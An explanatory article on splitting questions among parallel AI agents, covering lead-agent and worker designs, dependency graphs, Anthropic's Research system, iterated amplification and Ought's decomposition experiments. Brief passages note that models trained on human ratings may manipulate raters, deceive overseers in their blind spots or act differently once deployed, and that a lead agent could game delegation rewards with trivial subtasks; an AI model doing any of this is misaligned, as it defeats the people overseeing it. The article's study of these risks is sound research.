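# Splitting a question among parallel AI agents: benefits and risks of question decomposition

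## How a question is split, answered in parallel and recombined

Question decomposition, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of splitting one question into smaller questions whose answers together should answer it. One language model, the lead agent (many papers say "orchestrator"), splits the question, assigns the parts and usually writes the final answer. Each part goes to a worker (often "subagent"), which is another model or a further copy of the same one. An agent is essentially a language model that uses tools, such as web search, in a loop, which is roughly the definition in Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Products that research a topic on the web and write it up often use a lead agent and workers. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among the coding tools that can start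 workers and collect their results.

Much of the reasoning behind these systems concerns how much text a model can handle. Models read and write in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. A model's context is the text it can read while it answers, and the context window is the limit on that text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and counts the model's response as part of it. Anthropic puts the window of its current flagship models at up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Web pages fill the window surprisingly quickly, and a model's answers can get worse well before it is full. A token budget is the amount of text that a system may read or generate on a question, across all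 its agents.

### One question, start to finish

Suppose a parent asks such a system, "Which of Porto, Valencia or Lyon should my family move to next August, if we can pay 1,500 euros in rent and our daughter needs a school that teaches in English?"

The parent gives three candidates, a date and two conditions, and wants a choice rather than a list. The request doesn't specify, for example, how old the daughter is, whether the 1,500 euros include heating, or whether the family would accept a long school run in return for a cheaper flat. One person researching all this would keep these doubts in mind throughout. In a split system, the lead agent may be the only one that reads the parent's own words, in which case the workers won't know about any doubt it fails to notice or pass on.

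The lead agent first makes a plan. It works out what an answer would require and whether the question is worth splitting ("What is the average rent in Porto?" probably isn't). Here the plan might be to find out what 1,500 euros rents in each city, find the schools that teach in English and have places, and then compare. A long job can exceed the context window, so the lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature saves its plan to a separate memory. *PANINI-DR*, a research system from the University of California, Los Angeles (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate agent for planning and has software check the plan for structural errors before any research begins.

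Next come the briefs. A brief is the written instruction that a worker receives: its sub-question plus whatever background the lead agent passes on. Anthropic recommends that each one contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. One of the briefs for the parent's question might read:

> Find out whether a family of three can rent a flat in Valencia for at most 1,500 euros a month from August, and which schools there teach in English and take new pupils this autumn. Use current listings and the schools' own websites. Do not cover other cities. Reply in under 200 words, with links.

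The lead agent guessed the size of the family, which the parent never gave, and the worker cannot tell this guess from the facts. Besides writing the text, the lead agent may choose the worker's setup. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models do the lead agent's job, describes a new worker by its role, the model that runs it, the tools it may use, and its own local context.

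Each worker then starts with a context that holds little more than its brief. As it searches and opens pages, its context fills up with flat listings and school prospectuses that no other agent reads. Designers often want this isolation. In the system described in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), a worker cannot see the lead agent's context or communicate with other workers, so each one reasons independently. But isolation also makes it harder for workers to share what they find. Suppose the Valencia worker discovers that schools there want a deposit months before term starts. The Porto worker should check for the same thing, but, as Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) explains, such a finding has to go back through the lead agent, which must recognise that it matters elsewhere and forward it. If the lead agent waits for every worker to finish before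 acting, the finding arrives too late to be used in the first round.

A worker returns a sub-answer that is usually far shorter than the material behind it. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, a post from January 2026, describes a customer support system in which a worker reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. This compression lets a lead agent hold the findings of many workers in one context, but it sees only the evidence that the workers include with their conclusions. Some systems check sub-answers at this point. In PANINI-DR, a verifier agent compares each proposed sub-answer with the passages that the worker cited, and returns it with feedback if they do not support it.

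Aggregation combines the sub-answers into one answer to the original question. The lead agent usually does this, though *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a design in which a separate consolidation agent removes repetition, settles conflicts in the evidence and writes the final response with citations. Aggregation can also require judgment. In the family's case, if Porto meets both conditions and the other two cities each fail one, the answer is Porto. If all three cities meet both conditions, someone has to weigh a cheaper flat against a better school, and no worker has researched which matters more to the parent.

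Sometimes the lead agent cannot answer yet. For example, the English-language schools in Lyon may take only children over eleven, so the daughter's age now matters. The lead agent can ask the parent (if the product allows it), send out a worker to look for primary schools, or give an answer that depends on her age. A second round of briefs is common enough that designers plan for it. Turali and colleagues let a worker that is missing a fact stop and propose an extra sub-question. The planner can then revise the plan, reopening the findings that the change affects and keeping the rest.

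### Two ways to cut it

The Valencia brief belongs to a split by city. The lead agent could just as well have split the question by topic.

| | Cut by topic | Cut by city |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Two: rents, schools | Three: Porto, Valencia, Lyon |
| A typical sub-question | What does a family flat cost to rent in each of the three cities? | Can the family find both a flat and a school in Lyon? |
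| Work left for aggregation | Match rents with schools inside each city | Compare the cities with one another |

Splitting by city and splitting by topic cover the same six combinations of three cities and two topics, but they differ in which combinations share a context. A rent worker that covers all three cities will tend to apply one standard, with the same number of bedrooms and bills either included or excluded. Three city workers may each use a different standard, leaving the lead agent to compare a furnished two-bedroom flat in Porto with an unfurnished three-bedroom one in Lyon. However, the Lyon worker has information on both flats and schools, so it can detect that the affordable flats are an hour from the only suitable school, which a rent worker would miss because it has no information on school locations.

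Anthropic advises developers to split work where the contexts can truly be kept separate, such as market trends in Asia and in Europe. That favours splitting this question by city, though perhaps only slightly. The advice addresses splits by type of work, such as having one agent write software and another test it, and rents and schools depend on each other less than those tasks do.

### Dependencies and the order of work

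Sub-questions are entangled to the extent that they depend on one another. A dependency is a link between two sub-questions where a worker needs the answer to one to properly answer the other. A dependency graph maps these links. In the version that Turali and colleagues use, each sub-question is a point, as is the final answer, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first supplies information for the second. The arrows must never form a circle, because then no question on the circle could be answered first.

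For the city cut the graph is very plain:

- Porto → choice
- Valencia → choice
- Lyon → choice

No arrow connects one city with another, so all three workers can start at once. The topic cut looks just as simple, with one arrow from rents to the choice and one from schools. But suppose that the parent wants a flat within walking distance of the school:

- schools → rents near those schools → choice

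The rent worker now has to wait. The wording of the parent question doesn't show which of the two graphs is right, and the lead agent has to pick one before any agent has looked anything up.

Other questions leave less room for choice. Turali and colleagues work through one about the age of the US president's wife at the signing of the Camp David Accords. This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining several facts. Two workers can look up the signing date and the president at the same time, but her birth date has to wait until someone has established who she is:

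- president → wife → her birth date → her age
- signing date → her age

A worker's mistake also passes to the workers that rely on its answer. If the first worker names Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter, the later ones can research the wrong woman even if they make no mistakes themselves.

A split is parallel when the plan treats the sub-questions as independent and the workers run at the same time. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, describes parallel planning as writing all the sub-questions in one pass. This is fast, but if the sub-questions are not independent, a worker can receive one that makes no sense yet. For example, a worker researching rents might be told to price flats "near the school" before anyone has found a school.

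In a sequential split, each step depends on the result of the last, so the lead agent writes the next sub-question only after reading the previous answer. This suits the Camp David question, but it takes longer, and Shi and colleagues warn that noise and errors can build up as the chain grows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this approach "prompt chaining" when a developer has fixed the steps in advance.

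A split is recursive when workers split their own sub-questions again. The Valencia worker might give rents to one new worker and schools to another, combine their findings, and send a single sub-answer to the lead agent, which does not need to track the further split. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, describe the result as an execution tree, with the original question at the root and one agent at each branching point. In their system, an agent can run its workers one after another when later tasks depend on earlier results, or all at once when the tasks are independent. Because such a tree could grow without end, designers cap its depth. Lumer and Paul set the default limit at three.

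Many systems mix these arrangements. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, identifies a query's subtasks and their dependencies, then selects parallel, sequential, hierarchical or hybrid execution. An agent at the maximum depth does the work itself.

### Giving every agent the whole question

Several agents can work on a question without splitting it. Anthropic distinguishes "sectioning", in which different model calls take different subtasks, from "voting", in which the same task runs several times. Under voting, three agents would each receive the parent's entire question, and the system might return the city that most of them chose. In a debate, the agents also receive the entire question, but they read and criticise one another's answers before settling on one. Gao and colleagues place debate among the older designs, in which a developer sets the roles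 in advance, whereas a lead agent creates workers as the task requires.

If one of three voters fails, the system still has two complete answers, and disagreement between voters is a sign of a possible mistake. With a split question, if the Lyon worker fails, the comparison lacks information on Lyon. If that worker makes a mistake, no other worker has looked at Lyon and could contradict it. A designer can combine the two methods by sending the Lyon brief to three workers, at about three times the cost for that part.

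There are roughly three views on decomposition. *Factored Cognition*, from the AI reasoning research organisation Ought, proposes breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks so that people can supervise the steps. Builders of research products tend to value decomposition because parallel workers can cover more ground in less time. Others would give the whole question to one agent, as Yan (2025) argues in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, a post from the software company Cognition. They disagree about whether decomposition still helps when a single agent gets the same token budget as the group, whether splitting the question preserves the user's intent, whether combining the answers corrects errors or compounds them, and whether the sub-answers show the reasoning that actually produced the result.

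## The case for splitting questions so that people can check the reasoning

Developers often train language models on human judgments. For example, a person compares two summaries and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write summaries like it. This works only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) discuss tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough information to do such a task well, or to judge how well an AI system has done it.

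Developers can instead measure something easier that usually accompanies good work, such as user satisfaction. But a model trained to maximise satisfaction may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings. Waiting for long-term results isn't much better. Christiano and colleagues point out that for a public transit system, each new data point would arrive ten years late.

Splitting a question might produce parts that people can already judge. A person who can't tell which of two transit designs is better may still be able to check a comparison of average speeds and waiting times, or an estimate of construction costs based on similar projects. Someone then has to combine the answers, for example by weighing disruption during construction against a faster journey. If people can check the sub-answers and how they were combined, they can supervise an answer that none of them could have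 judged as a whole.

Splitting a question helps people check the reasoning only if hard questions can be divided into pieces small enough to judge, people judge those pieces reliably, and good pieces combine into a good answer. None of these assumptions is obviously true, and most of the research since 2018 concerns at least one of them.

### From a tree of people to a trained model

Christiano's purest version of the idea is a thought experiment called HCH, a deliberately recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". A person has a short time to answer a question. She can ask sub-questions of copies of herself, who have the same short time and can consult further copies. Each copy does only a little thinking, and they communicate in writing, so an inspector could read any exchange in the resulting tree of questions. Supporters hope that a large enough tree could answer questions far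 too hard for the original person to answer alone.

Nobody can copy a person thousands of times. Iterated amplification, the training method in the 2018 paper, uses a model to approximate the tree. Call the person H and the model X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and several copies of X working on one question. A round of training goes roughly like this:

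1. H receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H writes an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the original question and H's final answer, so that it learns to give such answers without help.

At first, the model X answers at random, so the person H gets no useful help and can answer only what a person can manage alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then rely on X for simple sub-questions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. As this cycle repeats, H and X together remain slightly more capable than X alone. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H picks sub-questions and combines answers, then takes H's place in generating the training data.

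*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest form as continually training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. If the imitation became perfect, M would equal Amp(M), so asking M would be the same as asking a person who can consult M, or a person who can consult people who can consult M, and so on without end. This unending structure is called HCH.

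The tree grows quickly. If H asks three sub-questions each time and X imitates perfectly, X matches one person after the first round, a team of 1 + 3 = 4 after the second and a team of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 after the third. After n rounds the team has (3ⁿ − 1)/2 members, or 29,524 after ten rounds, though H never handles more than three sub-answers at once. In practice X imitates imperfectly, and its mistakes on easy questions can introduce errors into the answers that H builds on them.

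Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training, and the trained model may learn to solve a problem in a completely different way from the human. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. But it also means that people have supervised only the steps behind the training answers, not the steps the trained model uses to answer a new question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version that adds some supervision of the model itself. In it, the human oversees the model, with the model's own help, whenever the target of training changes.

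Throwing the tree away also means the method is worth using only for questions that a person can split but not solve. If the person can answer a question directly, a developer can train on that answer and skip the decomposition.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, using a hand-written program as H. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 64 items are shuffled many times by the same fixed rule. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, H asks for its position after ten, then asks where an item starting from there would be after ten more. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network.

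X learned these tasks almost as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the program standing in for H had to split between 6,000 and 24,000 questions, depending on the task. So the training loop can work when someone already knows a good way to split the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

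### Summarising a novel from the bottom up

A team at OpenAI that included Christiano then tried summarizing novels, a task that is hard to judge because a person normally has to read the novel to rate the summary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to build a book's summary from summaries of its sections. They treated their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

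Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of these summaries, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and repeated this until one summary remained. Since later passages make little sense alone, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, as many as would fit. Human labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting such data without decomposition would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

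The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and often read more like lists of events.

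The whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step. This gap matters more for the oversight argument than the average quality does, because people who supervised only the steps would have overestimated the final result. The rating rule partly explains the gap. If the model misreads a passage and then faithfully summarises its own misreading one level up, the labeler at that level has no reason to mark the summary down.

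Some mistakes are hard to catch even at the lowest level. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand for a dance, but the passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A labeler who had seen only that passage might well have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues worry even more about information scattered through a book, such as small signs of growing resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. Every summary could then be accurate for its own passage while the final one missed a main theme.

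The tree did make some errors easier to trace. If the final summary contains an isolated fact, a person can follow it down through the levels to the original text. Training on small parts also carried over to larger ones. A model trained only on the first branch of each tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree.

One reason for splitting books was that the GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at once. A current model with a million-token window can read most novels whole, but the labeler still has to judge the summary without having read the book.

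### Testing the idea on people

Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim either way, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

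The judges had not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It hoped that any argument for a false claim would contain at least one faulty step, so the judges of that step could block the claim by noticing the fault.

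Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps. On average, between seven and eight people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. Ought therefore had to choose whose estimate would count and how high it had to be. The table gives the results for three choices. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that it classified correctly.

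| Estimate that counts for each step | Minimum to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the most sceptical judge) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median judge | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, and two of the three settings did only slightly better. Ought found the best setting afterwards by searching the same data. With that setting, judges accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. People who saw the main claim without an argument performed at chance, so the arguments probably helped. But Ought itself calls the method brittle, and the arguments were about a single page of text.

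The reasons for the errors are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Ought describes such cases with probabilities, where S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full review. Someone who sees only the quotation can reasonably believe the claim (P(S | q) > 0.6), but someone who has read the whole review would not (P(S | q, t) < 0.1). The judge made a reasonable mistake because the evidence against the claim was scattered across the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

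True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. In other cases the steps were too hard for judges, who saw subclaims that looked relevant and overlooked a gap between them and the main claim. Some wrong arguments may have no single step that a judge could identify as faulty, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

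In the film experiment, experts who had read the whole review built the arguments. Ought also had people split problems themselves, in a programming relay on mathematical puzzles like those on the website Project Euler. Each player had ten minutes before handing notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. In late 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, though a single player would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

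Many players spent much of their turn working out what the others had done. In the longest relay, 41 people made good progress on a puzzle but failed to solve it, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in ten minutes. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

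The relay is weak evidence against decomposition. Only 25 of the 40 puzzles had more than five players, so many attempts ended before they had much chance of success, and Ought ran no proper comparison with people working alone. The players were also beginners at this way of working. Still, they often couldn't leave self-contained tasks for one another, even though they had a strong reason to.

### Supervising steps instead of results

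Language models later made such tests cheaper to run. In an experiment described on the research group EleutherAI's blog, GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions with several layers of nesting, either directly or in steps.

| Depth of nesting | Correct when answering in steps | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Working in steps helped a great deal at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as depth increased, because the final answer is right only if every step is right. Arithmetic is also close to the easiest case for this method, since anyone can split an expression correctly and a calculator can check each step.

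Ought came to describe its aim in terms of a choice between two ways of building AI systems. In an outcome-based system, people supervise the final results, and training optimises the whole system to produce them. In a process-based system, people understand how the task is divided into steps and supervise those steps directly. Systems can fall anywhere between the two.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for judging a model's reasoning process rather than its results. The first is that for some tasks, people can't judge the final answer well without seeing the reasoning. Nobody can score a long-range forecast for years, for example, and until then its value depends on the assumptions and evidence behind it. Training that rewards forecasts for looking good may produce ones that are worse in ways that are hard to measure. The second reason is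 that a model trained on people's judgments of its results can gain by deceiving them where they have blind spots. In an extreme case, it could behave well in training and differently once in use.

In Ought's method, a developer writes a program that calls a language model several times, runs it on examples with known answers, and looks for the step that failed. To find out what placebo a medical trial had used, for instance, the program first looked for the relevant section of the paper, then asked the model to answer from it. If the answer was wrong, the developer could see whether the model had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer then improved that step, for example by splitting it into listing the paper's experiments and asking about each, and ran the program again. Ought built a tool called ICE for reading the record of a run, which could include thousands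 of calls.

On papers the developers had set aside for testing, accuracy on the placebo task rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65%. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. These tasks are real work for Elicit, Ought's research assistant.

These results don't show that people can supervise beyond their own ability. The supervisor was a developer who always had the correct answer to compare with. That helps in finding a broken step, but it isn't possible for questions beyond human scale. Reppert and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to helping the model use long texts. That help might matter less for later models, but being able to inspect a step would remain just as valuable. Inspection is useful only if the visible steps produced the answer, which researchers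 tested separately in 2023.

Correct sub-answers also don't guarantee a correct overall answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Press and colleagues in which, when a model had answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time. Prompting the model to reason in steps, or to ask itself follow-up questions, made these errors less common. A supervisor therefore needs to check how the sub-answers are combined, as well as the sub-answers themselves.

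According to the same review of earlier work, feedback on the process made the steps more accurate on school-level maths problems but took more human labelling than feedback on results. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to perform better eventually unless someone built better tools for process supervision. They thought process supervision was ahead in 2023 mainly because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one go.

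### Whether people can split hard questions at all

Some critics think the poor results with people were predictable from ordinary working life. HCH resembles an enormous bureaucracy, and bureaucracies often work badly even when most of their members mean well. Dividing up a problem requires someone to specify what each piece should deliver, and often nobody knows that until the work is well under way. For example, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract can talk at length with a lawyer who knows the law, but she would probably end up with a better contract if she were also an expert in contract law.

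The critics accept that some problems can be split well, as on an assembly line. But a general method for supervising advanced AI would work only if nearly all hard problems and their sub-problems could be split, and one part that can't be split could hold up the rest.

Christiano and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in 2018, when they argued that iterated amplification doesn't require an efficient team. Even if ten copies of the model do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the difference. The copies can also work one after another, so the method can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They are trained only to solve the problem they are given, and they have no careers to protect or conflicting interests. And despite their internal politics, human organisations often outperform individuals.

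The point about efficiency seems right to me for training, and it weakens the comparison with companies, which have to be efficient to survive. The point about politics is less convincing. Even honest copies are more likely to pass an answer up the tree if it sounds urgent or striking, whether or not it is correct. In a tree with tens of thousands of members, some such answers will probably reach the top.

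Another reply is that the trees so far have been too small. Ought expected a tree five levels deep to judge more claims reliably than one with two levels, since each step could be simpler. It could not establish from its data whether two levels were better than one. Under the rule that every step must pass, larger trees also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, independently of one another, a sound argument with four steps passes about 66% of the time and one with twenty steps about 12%. The steps would have to become much easier to judge as the tree grew, or the rule would have to tolerate some mistakes.

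If people are bad at splitting problems, models might do it for them. Reppert and colleagues expected developers to automate their process eventually, and Wu and colleagues suggested that a model that learned where to split a book might avoid some of the errors of a fixed rule. A model could also try many more decompositions than a person could. But someone still has to judge whether the sub-questions cover the original question. That requires a view of the whole problem, which the argument for decomposition assumes people lack. They could ask sub-questions about the split itself, such as what it leaves out, but this helps only if those questions are easier to answer.

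Finally, models work differently from people. A relay player could spend all ten minutes reading notes that a current model would read in seconds, and a developer can give every copy of a model the same working method at once, while each new human player has to learn it. I therefore put little weight on the relay as a forecast of what models can do. The errors with the film reviews and the novels are harder to dismiss, because a faster or more capable worker would also have lacked the text needed to avoid them. A human judge took "kids" literally and a language model turned a dance into a marriage proposal because the text that would have corrected them was somewhere else.

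## The case for splitting questions to cover more ground in less time

Companies that build research tools usually split questions for a more practical reason. One agent can read only so much, and it reads one thing at a time. This reason holds even if nobody checks the steps. A business that wants a list of every supplier in an industry by this afternoon may never look at a sub-answer, as long as the list is complete and correct.

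Several agents can together read more than fits in one agent's context window. If ten workers each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and send back 1,000 tokens, the group has read 1.5 million tokens, too many for a million-token window, while the lead agent has read only 10,000.

Splitting a text can help even when all of it would fit in one model's context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-5, on texts of increasing length, with a system that passes pieces of each text to other models. GPT-5 had a window of 272,000 tokens, but the splitting system did consistently better on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

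An agent working alone can also get stuck on whatever it finds first. In the family's case, an agent that finds an excellent school in Porto might spend its next twenty searches on the school's fees and bus routes. By the time it turns to Lyon, most of its context is about Porto. A worker assigned to Lyon never sees the Porto material. Anthropic argues that giving agents separate instructions, tools and search paths makes the result depend less on early finds. This is a design argument rather than a measurement, but it fits Anthropic's experience with early versions of its system, where agents distracted one another with too many updates.

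### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic described the Research feature of its Claude assistant in June 2025. The feature's lead agent saves its plan because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

After saving the plan, the lead agent starts three to five workers at once. Each worker searches, evaluates the results, identifies what is still missing, and writes its next query. Anthropic tells its agents to start with short, broad queries and narrow down later, because the agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned very little. A worker can also use three or more tools at the same time, for example to open several pages.

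When every worker has finished and the lead agent needs no further round, a citation agent, separate from the one that wrote the report, searches the source documents for the passage that supports each claim in the report.

The instructions also tell the lead agent how much effort a question deserves:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 workers | 10–15 per worker |
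| Complex research | More than 10 workers | Depends on how the lead agent divides the work |

Under these rules, the family's question would get three workers and between 30 and 45 tool calls. Anthropic added the rules because models are bad at judging how much effort a question needs. Early versions of its system started as many as 50 workers for simple queries, or kept searching the web for sources that didn't exist. Some workers also repeated one another's searches, which Anthropic blamed on vague briefs.

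The lead agent can't redirect a worker that is already running, and one slow worker can hold up the whole system. Anthropic accepted these limits in 2025 because waiting for a complete set of results keeps coordination simple. It expected to let agents run more independently as models improved.

### What Anthropic measured

On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic didn't publish the two scores behind it, so the rise could have been from 10 points to 19 or from 40 to 76.

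One of Anthropic's examples was a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The system found the right answers because its lead agent could divide the search among workers. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The question is very well suited to splitting, since no company's board depends on another's. Anthropic says that its system does especially well on broad questions like this, and that most coding is a poor fit.

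The comparison doesn't control for how many tokens each side used. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents used about 15 times as many as a chat. If both figures apply to similar questions, the group used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic writes that systems with several agents work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

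It bases this on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, where differences in token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a single agent with more tokens would have caught up. But they make it quite possible that much of the 90.2% came from reading more rather than from splitting, so later researchers compared the two designs at equal budgets.

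A better model can also improve results. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget. A single agent can now work with a context window of a million tokens, up from 200,000 in 2025, so it would get through much more of a list of board members before running out of room.

Using more agents doesn't guarantee better sources. Anthropic used a language model to grade reports for accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality, but it was human testers who noticed that the agents preferred content farms (sites full of cheap articles written to rank well in search engines) to lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. Adding more agents with the same preference would have brought back more content farm articles. Anthropic changed the agents' instructions instead.

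### How much time the split saves

Anthropic also reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. To see how such savings can arise, suppose the lead agent plans for 1 minute, five workers take 4 minutes each, a sixth takes 9, and combining the answers takes 2.

- In parallel: 1 + 9 + 2 = 12 minutes
- In sequence: 1 + (5 × 4) + 9 + 2 = 32 minutes

Six workers have made the job about 2.7 times as fast, not six times. The slowest worker sets the limit, and the other five spend 5 minutes waiting for it. In general, if planning takes p, combining takes c and worker i takes wᵢ, the two times are:

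- T(parallel) = p + max(wᵢ) + c
- T(sequence) = p + Σwᵢ + c

Dividing the five short tasks further would save no time. Dividing the long one into parts of 5 and 4 minutes would bring the total down to 8 minutes, if the lead agent could tell in advance which task would be long. No number of workers can bring the total below the 3 minutes the lead agent needs for planning and combining. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

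Adding workers also makes it more likely that at least one will be slow. If each worker has an independent 10% chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 47% in a group of six and 88% in a group of 20. A system can set a deadline and go on without the late answer, but then the result won't cover that worker's part of the question.

Follow-up rounds also add to the total. If the lead agent needs another minute to write new briefs and the slowest new worker takes 4 minutes, the family waits 17 minutes instead of 12. A question whose parts depend on one another may need many rounds, and the lead agent has to wait for the slowest worker in each.

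Splitting the question among parallel workers doesn't make the answer cheaper. They do the same 29 minutes of work whether they run at the same time or one after another, and several may have to read the same background.

Anthropic's reported 90% cut in time comes from both running several workers at once and letting each worker use several tools at once. Five workers alone would cut the time by only 80%, even if they divided the work perfectly and planning took no time. A single agent could also use several tools at once, so part of the reported cut doesn't require splitting the question.

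### Training a model to split

Anthropic taught its lead agent to delegate mainly by writing better instructions. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a model to delegate with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward.

If training rewards only the final answer, nobody can tell which agent deserves the credit. A worker may have made a mistake even though the final answer is correct, and a single bad sub-answer among twenty good ones can make the final answer wrong. Moonshot therefore trains only the lead agent. The workers are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and the lead agent learns from their replies much as it would from web pages. To save computing power, training starts with small models as workers and moves to larger ones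 later.

The other difficulty is that the lead agent may never learn to delegate. At the start of training it is bad at managing workers, so doing everything itself earns more, and it settles into that habit. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse". Its reward for an answer y to a task x has three terms:

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The term r_perf measures how good the final answer is, and r_parallel rewards the lead agent for starting workers, so that it tries splitting questions. With only these two terms, the lead agent could collect reward by starting dozens of workers with nothing useful to do. So r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the workers complete, though it could presumably still get this reward by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. Early on, a lead agent that splits a question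 and gets it wrong still receives some reward. By the end, it receives none for the splitting itself, so it should split only where this improves the answer or helps it finish within its limits.

Moonshot counts those limits in "critical steps", which work like the parallel time above. An episode consists of T stages. In each stage t the lead agent takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of workers:

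CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that worker i takes. If the lead agent takes one step and its six workers take 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, the stage counts as 10 critical steps, although the agents took 30 in total. Adding a seventh worker that takes 4 steps doesn't change the count. Splitting the nine-step task between two workers that take 5 and 4 steps reduces it to 6. Dividing the work more evenly therefore lowers the count, but adding workers doesn't unless they shorten the longest branch.

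Critical steps measure waiting time, not total computation, so a hundred workers taking nine steps each in parallel count the same as one worker taking nine steps. Moonshot's training includes a separate reward for using fewer tokens.

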